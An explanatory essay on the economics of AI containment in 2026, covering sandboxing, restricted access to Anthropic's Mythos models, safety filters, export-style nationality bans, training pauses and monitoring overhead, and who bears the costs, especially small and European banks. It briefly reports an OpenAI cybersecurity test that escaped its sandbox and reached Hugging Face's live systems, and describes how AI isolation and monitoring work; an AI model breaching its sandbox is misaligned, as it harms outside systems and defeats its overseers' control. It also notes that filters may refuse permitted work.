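# Who bears the costs of AI containment measures such as sandboxing and deployment restrictions

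## What AI containment involves and what counts as its cost

AI containment means any step that limits what an AI system can reach, or who can use it, to prevent harm. Developers take some of these steps voluntarily, and governments order others. The people who bear the burden often neither created the danger nor gain most from the protection. Small US banks were in that position in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, and it allowed only about fifty organisations to use it. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) described how a handful of the largest US lenders were using the model to find flaws in their systems and then repairing them. Smaller banks had no direct access, though the large ones passed on some of their findings.

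Reuters' sources also said that small banks went without Mythos Preview because of its price and the processing power it needs. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model. Some small banks would probably not have used Mythos even if Anthropic had sold it to anyone who asked, so the restriction itself did them little harm.

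### Five kinds of measure

The most literal form of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which developers or testers run a system without free access to outside networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable at a given time), distinguishes between tooling, host and network isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may use and whether it may execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping into the machine it runs on or tampering with it, and network isolation controls its contact with outside systems, including the internet. Whoever runs the test decides how strict each type of isolation is, and the owners of other systems on the internet normally have no say. In July 2026, a cybersecurity test at OpenAI reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and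 data, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

A technical sandbox isolates a system from its surroundings, whereas a regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme that lets firms try out products in the real world under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* dates regulatory sandboxes to 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched one for financial technology.

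Under selected access, the model runs normally, but most people cannot become customers. This kept small banks from using Mythos, which Anthropic offered through a programme called Project Glasswing. The developer chooses who gets access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) concluded that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Governments may also take part in the decision. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for security professionals who want wider access, the company and the US government together review every application for its most permissive tier.

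Safety filters restrict requests rather than customers, using software or training to make a model refuse what its developer judges dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. Security teams can apply to Anthropic to loosen the filters. If Anthropic approves, it can later narrow or withdraw the permission if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it warns approved users that the model may still refuse some permitted work.

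A ban by nationality or territory excludes people regardless of how they intend to use the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to the company's account, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Access still depended on territory after the order was relaxed. Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted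 access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported in July that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, and that most of those were the British operations of American lenders.

Compute limits and pauses take effect earliest, by restricting the chips and calculations used to produce a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but governments can force similar restraint on others by controlling chip exports. Both measures withhold a model that does not exist yet, so customers cannot point to a product they have lost.

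### Four kinds of cost

Spending is the easiest cost to see because it appears in the accounts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process that triggered it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* called this a "substantial safety overhead". Users spend money too. A firm that wants Anthropic's filters loosened for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) must carry out background checks, control its testers' devices and replace its access keys at least every seven days.

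Forgone benefits are also a cost of containment, though nobody is billed for them. One of Reuters' sources said Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of weaknesses ranked low to moderate at the banks that had it. A bank without the model does not learn which of its own weaknesses it has missed. The cost to that bank is the difference in value between the restricted model and the best substitute it can get, which can be much smaller than the model's full value. Anthropic offered a wider set of organisations Claude Security, a scanning product built on its public models. By May, European banks were discussing an alternative to Mythos with the French developer Mistral, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

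Anthropic has tested both versions of the same underlying model, which gives a nearly direct measurement of the filters' effect. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference of less than one percentage point to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This is the developer's own figure for a single test, and it doesn't show how much the filters affect security work, where they have far more to block.

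A measure can also shift danger from one party to another. American Banker's *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers*, an opinion piece, argues that the roughly fifty organisations with Mythos can patch their flaws before attackers arrive, and that the community banks, credit unions and payment firms outside the group become targets. This assumes that attackers go where defences are weakest. Some surely do, but others go where the money is and would prefer a large bank even after it had patched. Sandboxes also shift risk when they leak. Hugging Face bore part of the danger when OpenAI set out to learn what its models could do.

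Lost freedom or standing can be a cost even when nobody loses money. Anthropic's foreign employees lost permission to use their own company's models because of their nationality. An independent security researcher who wants looser filters must produce a government identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and must usually accept that Anthropic will retain data on the work. Restrictions can also affect people the government isn't targeting. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality, and such a check would require Americans to prove theirs too. For a country, the cost is dependence on models built elsewhere. Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry had appointed as an adviser on AI in banking,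 saw the Mythos episode as a reason for Britain to build its own models.

The harm that containment is meant to prevent is a reason for containment, not part of its cost. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, but notes that the figure is hard to estimate. Banks with access to Mythos were patching in days what used to take them weeks, and expected to take systems offline more often. This is expensive, but the expense comes from the flaws and from the arrival of machines that can find them. The banks would have had to hurry more if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for people who work on financial services for the poor, describes a July 2024 ransomware attack on an Indian technology supplier that disrupted payments at nearly 300 small institutions. Mythos did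 not exist then, so restrictions on it could not have caused the disruption.

A workable test is to ask which losses would disappear if the measure were removed but the danger remained. Those are costs of containment, while losses that would stay or grow are due to the danger. A restriction may prevent far more harm than it causes for society as a whole and still leave a particular bank exposed, because the bank does not share in that benefit unless somebody arranges it.

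### Where a cost comes to rest

Economists use the word "incidence" for who ultimately bears a cost, as opposed to who is first charged with it. In the standard example, a tax on employers, the employer pays the treasury, but if wages then rise more slowly than they would have without the tax, workers bear part of it.

Containment costs are passed on in the same way. When OpenAI hires people to watch its models, it can accept a lower profit, spend less on something else or raise its prices, and how much it can raise them depends on how readily its customers would leave. A bank that pays more for the model can in turn charge its borrowers more. Non-monetary costs are passed on too. If a small bank misses a flaw and an intruder finds it, the damage reaches depositors, who may never have heard of the model, through frozen accounts, failed payments or exposed personal data.

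Prices alone do not show who bears the cost of containment. Mike Krieger of Anthropic told Reuters that the company weighed both safety and business needs when it set prices, and that they had to be high enough to fund the business. The fivefold price of Mythos Preview therefore cannot be treated as the cost of containment alone. Mythos 5.2 later sold from $8 for input and $40 for output, about a third of the earlier price. Anthropic still restricted it to vetted organisations, so something other than containment must have moved the price.

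Subsidies shift part of the cost back to the developer. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists community and regional banks among those it will favour. These sums may overstate what the developers give up, because credits could be valued at a selling price that is higher than the cost of the computing.

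### Worse off compared with what?

Calling something a loss means comparing it with another situation, the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether it counts as a loss before anyone looks at the facts. Suppose a large bank and a small bank each expect to lose $1 million a year to break-ins. A developer then gives a new model that finds flaws early to the large bank only. Suppose also that releasing the model to everyone would have helped criminals more than the banks.

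| Situation | Large bank's expected loss | Small bank's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last year, before the model | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| This year, model for the large bank only | $0.4m | $1.0m |
| This year, model for everyone, criminals included | $1.5m | $1.5m |

Whether the restriction made the small bank worse off depends on the comparison. Compared with last year, the large bank has gained $0.6 million and the small bank is no better or worse off. Compared with its rival, the small bank is $0.6 million a year behind, which may affect its insurance premiums and what it can offer depositors. Compared with an open release (bottom row), the small bank is $0.5 million better off. The bank could fairly reply that the developer had another option, which was to vet both banks and keep the criminals out. Both banks would then expect to lose $0.4 million.

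The comparison changes again if risk moves from one bank to the other. Suppose some of the criminals who used to attack the large bank turn to the small one, raising its expected loss to $1.2 million. The small bank is now worse off than it was last year and worse off than its rival, though still better off than under open release. So an excluded firm has lost nothing compared with last year only if the danger it faces has not grown. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. The company wrote in June that it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. A bank with unpatched software can no longer have last year's level of safety, with or without containment.

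The loss from withdrawing a model also depends on the baseline, though it seems clearer than the loss from never offering the model at all. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June. Its customers lost a tool they had the day before, but they were no worse off than at the start of the month, except perhaps for the hours they had spent on plans that depended on it.

The small banks' position has changed since the spring. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order on 2 June directing federal agencies to help community banks gain access to security tools, including frontier models. Business News This Week's *ICBA, OpenAI Announce Strategic Alliance to Bring Frontier AI Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that in October the banks' trade association and OpenAI announced a route to subsidised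 access for eligible members. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for its basic security tier within two days. Once a small bank gets access, the gap with its larger rivals narrows, but the bank still bears the losses from any break-in that an earlier scan would have prevented.

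## How developers pay for containment and pass the cost on

Developers usually bear the cost of containment before they can pass any of it on to customers. They buy the isolated machines and the monitoring, and they lose time when work stops.

### What developers spend

After its test reached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused any work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reopened a narrower, safer route fairly quickly, then went through the paused workloads one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed rebuilding. Model-written code must now run in a stronger sandbox, and OpenAI has arranged its networks so that one compromised workload should not be enough to reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports "great cost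 and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

OpenAI monitors a model with small detectors that inspect its internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference (inference means running a trained model), with wide variation between workloads. At that rate, monitoring $5 million of inference costs the company about another $1 million.

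Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to compliance, security and monitoring teams, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). More than 100 others are following, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes them as technical employees. The company had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to its stock market prospectus, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A hundred people are about 2% of that, though surely a larger share of the staff who can build a frontier model.

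Anthropic also trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. Only part of this is a cost of containment. The clusters make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. A company would protect its weights even if it didn't care about public safety.

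Safety research takes computing power that could have served customers or trained a stronger model. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, on aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than humans behaves as humans intend.

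### The pauses of 2026

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but weakened that promise in February.

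OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning interrupted some of Astra's training, and the largest planned run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

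Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would grow if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." Smaller research runs continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

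Anthropic is the only source for the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a list of risks for investors. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The piece still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems right.

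Most of Anthropic's loss from the delay comes later, when the new model reaches the market after its rivals. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion in six weeks. At that rate, each 1% of sales that customers took elsewhere for six weeks would cost it about $78 million. Anthropic also has to pay for chips during the delay. One of its supply agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which the company expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Those payments continue whether or not pre-training has begun. But Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool, and demand has historically exceeded it, so chips that are not training the next model can serve paying customers.

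### How much buyers pay

Economists have a standard formula for how a new cost divides between buyers and sellers in a competitive market. It uses the elasticities of supply and demand, which are the percentages by which the quantities supplied and demanded change when the price changes by 1%, ignoring minus signs.

Buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose containment adds $1 to the cost of each unit, and the price rises by some fraction of that dollar. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to that fraction times the demand elasticity. Sellers absorb the rest of the dollar and cut output in proportion to that remaining fraction times the supply elasticity. The market settles where the two cuts are equal, and solving for the fraction gives the formula.

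The side that is less able to walk away when the price changes bears more of the added cost. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, buyers bear 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, so each dollar of added cost raises the price by 80 cents and sellers absorb the other 20 cents. If the elasticities are swapped, buyers bear only 20%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

This assumes that every seller faces the cost. If only one developer tightens its monitoring, its customers can switch to a competitor, so demand for its product is far more elastic than demand for AI in general. With a demand elasticity of 8 and the same supply elasticity of 2, its buyers bear only 20% of the cost. A cautious developer therefore has a commercial reason to want common rules. OpenAI has argued for such rules, saying that without them a more careful company would lose to less careful ones.

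The market for frontier models also has few sellers, each with some power over its price. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any rise in its unit cost. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of 3, the monopolist's most profitable price is one and a half times its unit cost, so an extra dollar of cost raises the price by $1.50 and buyers pay more than the full increase. Frontier developers have rivals, so the share they pass on depends on how those rivals set prices as well as on how customers respond.

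When chips are scarce, monitoring also takes up computing power that customers want to buy. If a developer had no spare chips and monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for each request, the developer could serve about a sixth fewer requests. Customers would then face higher prices or longer waits, even if the developer's spending had not changed.

### Fixed costs and small firms

The formula covers only costs that rise with each unit sold. An isolated cluster and the team that runs it cost about the same however many tokens the developer sells. A firm already charging its most profitable price cannot recover these fixed costs by charging more, because it would lose more from reduced sales than it gained from the higher price, so its owners bear them at first. Customers may pay later if some firms leave the market or never enter, and the remaining firms raise prices because they face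 less competition.

A fixed cost takes a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $5 million security programme would take 10% of revenue at a firm with annual revenue of $50 million, which could be its entire profit, but only 0.01% at a firm with revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, so the programme would cost it less than two hours of revenue.

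A small firm may not need the same programme. One that builds a product on somebody else's model has no frontier weights to protect, and a law can exempt it. A firm about to reach the frontier is a harder case, because it is exempt only until its model crosses the threshold, and then it must pay the full fixed cost before the model has earned anything. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related complaint about Amodei's proposals from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil. Le Pogam argued that rules for laboratories that can afford armies of lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out.

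### Where the computing for safety research should come from

A developer that wants more computing power for safety research can take it from customers or from research that makes models more capable. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare the two options. It simulates one laboratory during an 18-month "takeoff" from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research gets 5%, and customers get 45%.

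Computing for the same extra safety work can come from customers or from capability research, but the side effects differ. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, while taking it from research does. That delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger system arrives, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer and postpones the better services that the finished system would provide. In the model, research speed depends on the square root of the computing used, and total computing keeps growing, so halving the research share delays completion by 4.1 months.

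Gan measures both options by the services that customers lose, and caps the loss at 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. The value of those services also rises with the square root of computing, so an 11.5% loss lets the customers' share of computing fall from 45% to 45% × 0.885², or 35.2%. The other 9.8 percentage points go to safety research, which raises its share to 14.8%.

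The next unit of safety computing could come from customers or from capability research, and the better choice depends on what happens to research chips once the takeoff ends. If they can all serve customers at once, customers lose a lot from delay. Taking computing from customers then removes 0.084 of cumulative hazard (the danger of catastrophe added up over the period) for each unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research, so customers should give up the computing. If none of the freed chips can serve customers, customers lose little from delay, the figure for research rises to 0.111, and capability research should contribute too. The two sources remove the same amount of hazard per unit of service lost when customers get 63.5% of all computing after the takeoff.

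Three conditions shift that line towards taking computing from capability research. A laboratory that already spends most of its computing on this research loses less time from a given cut. If safety knowledge grows largely without dedicated computing, slower progress gives it time to accumulate. And when customers have already given up a lot, each further cut hurts them more. With a cap of 34.5% on lost services instead of 11.5%, capability research is the better source whatever happens to the freed chips.

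The first of these conditions may already hold. Gan finds that the answer reverses if capability research takes more than about 64% of computing, and that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. But some of that 73% must be safety work and internal use. Gan elsewhere estimates that Anthropic's paying customers account for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending, so everything else could be as little as 62%. These figures are too close to the 64% threshold for me to base a policy on them.

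In the main case, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when customers fund safety early in the takeoff. These figures need even more caution because they depend on risk judgments borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate. The model also contains no prices, as Gan acknowledges, so it cannot show who bears the cost in money. Customers might get less computing and a lower bill, or they might get less computing at the old price and so pay more per unit.

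### Whether leading firms profit from a slowdown

Critics have long suspected that the firms asking for restraint expect to gain from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to shape the rules to protect itself from competition. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. Economist Alex Tabarrok has also doubted the charge, according to UA.News, because firms usually shape rules slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is taking place before an audience wary of the industry. However, a firm can still profit from restraints that its leaders sincerely support.

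EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller rivals from catching up, and that a pause would give the laboratories time to earn back what they spent on existing models. A pause could also keep hardware useful for longer. If $40 billion of chips last five years instead of four, their yearly cost falls from $10 billion to $8 billion.

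The hardware argument fits Anthropic poorly. Anthropic rents much of its computing under cloud agreements worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. If chips had a longer working life, their owners would be the first to gain. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and that the company warned investors that slow growth could strain its finances. Besides, chips age because manufacturers bring out better ones, and a pause at one AI laboratory will not stop that.

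The competition argument depends on whether a firm slows down alone, since that gives its rivals an opening. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot but kept it for further testing, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* judged that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", though nobody can know how an earlier launch would have gone.

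In his November essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but not always.

Industry-wide rules let the leading developers slow down without losing ground to one another, but who benefits depends on the form of the rule. A costly standard that every developer must meet favours firms that can spread the cost over large sales. A ban on training beyond a given capability until safety improves stops the leaders first and lets the others narrow the gap. Amodei has asked for both kinds of rule: mandatory testing and audits, and a power to block models that cross a threshold without better safeguards. The first could entrench Anthropic, while the second would reduce its lead unless something else held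 the followers back.

Anthropic's share price does not clearly show whether investors expected the delay to hurt or help the company. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

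## Who is left out when a model goes only to selected organisations

A developer that delays a model loses time and sales. When it instead releases the model to a few organisations, much of the loss falls on those it leaves out, and how much they lose depends on whose software they run.

### How Anthropic chose the members

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it, though Anthropic did not name them. Members could use the model defensively, on their own code and on open-source software.

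Anthropic chose the members and talked to the US government before it expanded the programme on 2 June. The expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic required each to meet its security standards, and picked organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company did not publish this list either. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

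These criteria favour suppliers over users. A company whose code runs on hundreds of millions of machines passes easily, while a bank with 50,000 depositors fails, however badly an attack would hurt its customers. This is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with a limited number of places, but it gives little weight to what an excluded organisation could lose. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but by June about 200 organisations had been offered this model.

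Anthropic has since widened access to more organisations. In August it extended access to a later model, Mythos 5, partly through security companies' products, and since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 at one of three levels of access.

### What the members gained

The best measurement of the members' gain comes from public records of software flaws. When a vendor or researcher discloses a flaw, it normally gets an identifier in an international list, along with a date, the vendor's name and often the finder's. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, combined all 176,384 flaws published on that list between January 2024 and October 2026 with 720 that appeared only in China's national database, then identified whose products each flaw affected.

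Mosk compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before and the six months after the launch. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. They had other, weaker AI tools. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 21.4.

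His method is known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(1 + flaws disclosed) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for how many flaws each firm usually discloses, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed at all the firms in a given month. β is the remaining change, particular to firms with access, and Mosk estimated it at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Those with access had averaged 29 flaws a month each, and the estimate implies about 36 more. The number of high-impact flaws, those that can do the most damage, rose to about two and a half times its earlier level.

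Several checks support this result. When Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier, he found no effect. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, left the estimate unchanged, although the nine firms had only ten flaws in total, too few to change it much. The members' own security teams went from finding about 4 published flaws a month per firm to 32, which suggests that the model was producing new discoveries. The firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

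However, the Chinese comparison probably overstates what a large Western firm lost by being left out. When Mosk compared the members with 26 large firms from other countries that were not in the programme at its launch, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Part of the difference is due to timing, because this comparison ends in May, before any of the 26 could have joined in the expansion, and the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. The 26 could also use better public models than the Chinese firms could, so 40% is the better guide to what a Western company without access lost in those two months.

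Finding more flaws improves security only if attackers would otherwise have used them. The number of members' flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to the 26 other firms. The share exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a drop of about two thirds from 1.4% before the launch, but this does not show that attacks fell.

The larger number of disclosures explains most of this decline in the share of flaws exploited. Before the launch, the 13 members disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.7%. If the members disclose another 470 flaws a month that no attacker exploits, the share falls to 0.8% even though the number of attacks stays the same. Mosk himself calls the decline suggestive. So far, members have removed many hidden flaws, but no fall in attacks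 has been measured. A fall may come later, because the attacks in those months that used previously unknown flaws had mostly been prepared before the launch.

The same counts are some evidence against the fear that criminals would switch from attacking protected firms to attacking unprotected ones. If many had done so, the number of exploited flaws in members' products should have fallen relative to the number in other large firms' products. But numbers this small could hide a moderate shift. The catalogues also record only flaws in published products, so they would omit a break-in through software that a small bank wrote for itself.

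### Outside researchers

Large software companies pay independent researchers "bug bounties" for flaws they report. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, all credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one with no such background, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

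Outside reports to the member firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024, so the 57% fall does not mean that outside reporting collapsed. The figure compares established researchers with different histories, and some of the fall may continue a drift that began in 2025. The fall is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years among the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on members' code.

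Mosk counted credits rather than payments, so whether the researchers lost income is unknown. A researcher could find as many flaws as before and still earn less if the new vendors paid less. The vendors they moved to got extra scrutiny of their code, so Project Glasswing also benefited firms outside it.

### Users who receive the patches

Organisations outside Project Glasswing, such as a clinic in Nairobi or a bank in Frankfurt, can install the same Windows and Linux patches as JPMorganChase. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. Anyone who updated the browser got the fixes. The number of organisations with access therefore greatly understates how many people the programme protects.

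The repairs also seem to be released quickly. Mosk found that member companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that the Zero Day Initiative passed on from outside researchers. Organisations that package Linux for users still shipped fixes after a median of one day. His data cover only disclosed flaws and vendors' repairs, so they don't show how many flaws remain in the software or how many machines still run the old version because users haven't installed the fixes.

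Users who patch slowly may be worse off for a while. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and the number of flaws in members' products with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers have not visibly taken advantage of this, but keeping up with the patches takes work. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many as usual. A large company has staff to test and install them all, while a small one may have a single technician or an outside contractor.

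### Organisations whose own software nobody scanned

Patches from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation don't fix code that a bank wrote itself or bought from a supplier outside the programme. Many banks have a lot of such code, some of it decades old.

European banks spent the spring waiting for access to Mythos. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British banks would have access "in the next week" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks*, 2026). Five days later, CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that access for European banks was days or weeks away. At the end of May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had still not worked out access (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

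Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* attributes the delay to the US government, which feared that powerful hacking tools would spread too widely overseas. The article's chronology is doubtful because it places the announcement of Project Glasswing after weeks of talks with European banks. But the US government could block foreign access, as its June export order on two newer Anthropic models showed.

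Euro zone banks were still excluded on 7 July, when the European Central Bank told them to submit plans by 31 October for defending against AI-enabled attacks. They had to prepare for this class of model without access to Mythos to test their systems. The central bank postponed a separate survey of their technology to free up staff, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that large cyber disruptions could set off runs on companies or countries seen as less secure. If depositors came to see European banks as less secure, exclusion could cost those banks money before anyone attacked them.

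OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 as a substitute for the restricted model, which reduced what they lost by being excluded. The gap between the two models on ExploitBench is still substantial, though the test measures how well a model attacks software rather than how much safer it makes a bank.

Small lenders in poor countries had a weaker claim under Anthropic's criteria and fewer alternatives. FinDev Gateway said it was unclear whether the protection would reach microfinance institutions, mobile-money operators and community banks, many of which cannot afford to build equivalent defences. These lenders benefit from patches to common software, but they are still vulnerable through local suppliers, such as the Indian company hit by ransomware in 2024. A developer could protect hundreds of lenders at once by admitting such a supplier, but a threshold of 100 million people could easily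 exclude it. Anthropic does accept suppliers that are large enough, such as Broadridge, which provides technology to much of the financial industry and joined in June.

Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, claims more broadly that no African government, operator or university has access to Mythos. This is true of the members he lists, but he cannot know whether it is true of the rest, because Anthropic named almost none of the organisations it added in June. He also dates the programme to the autumn of 2025, about half a year too early.

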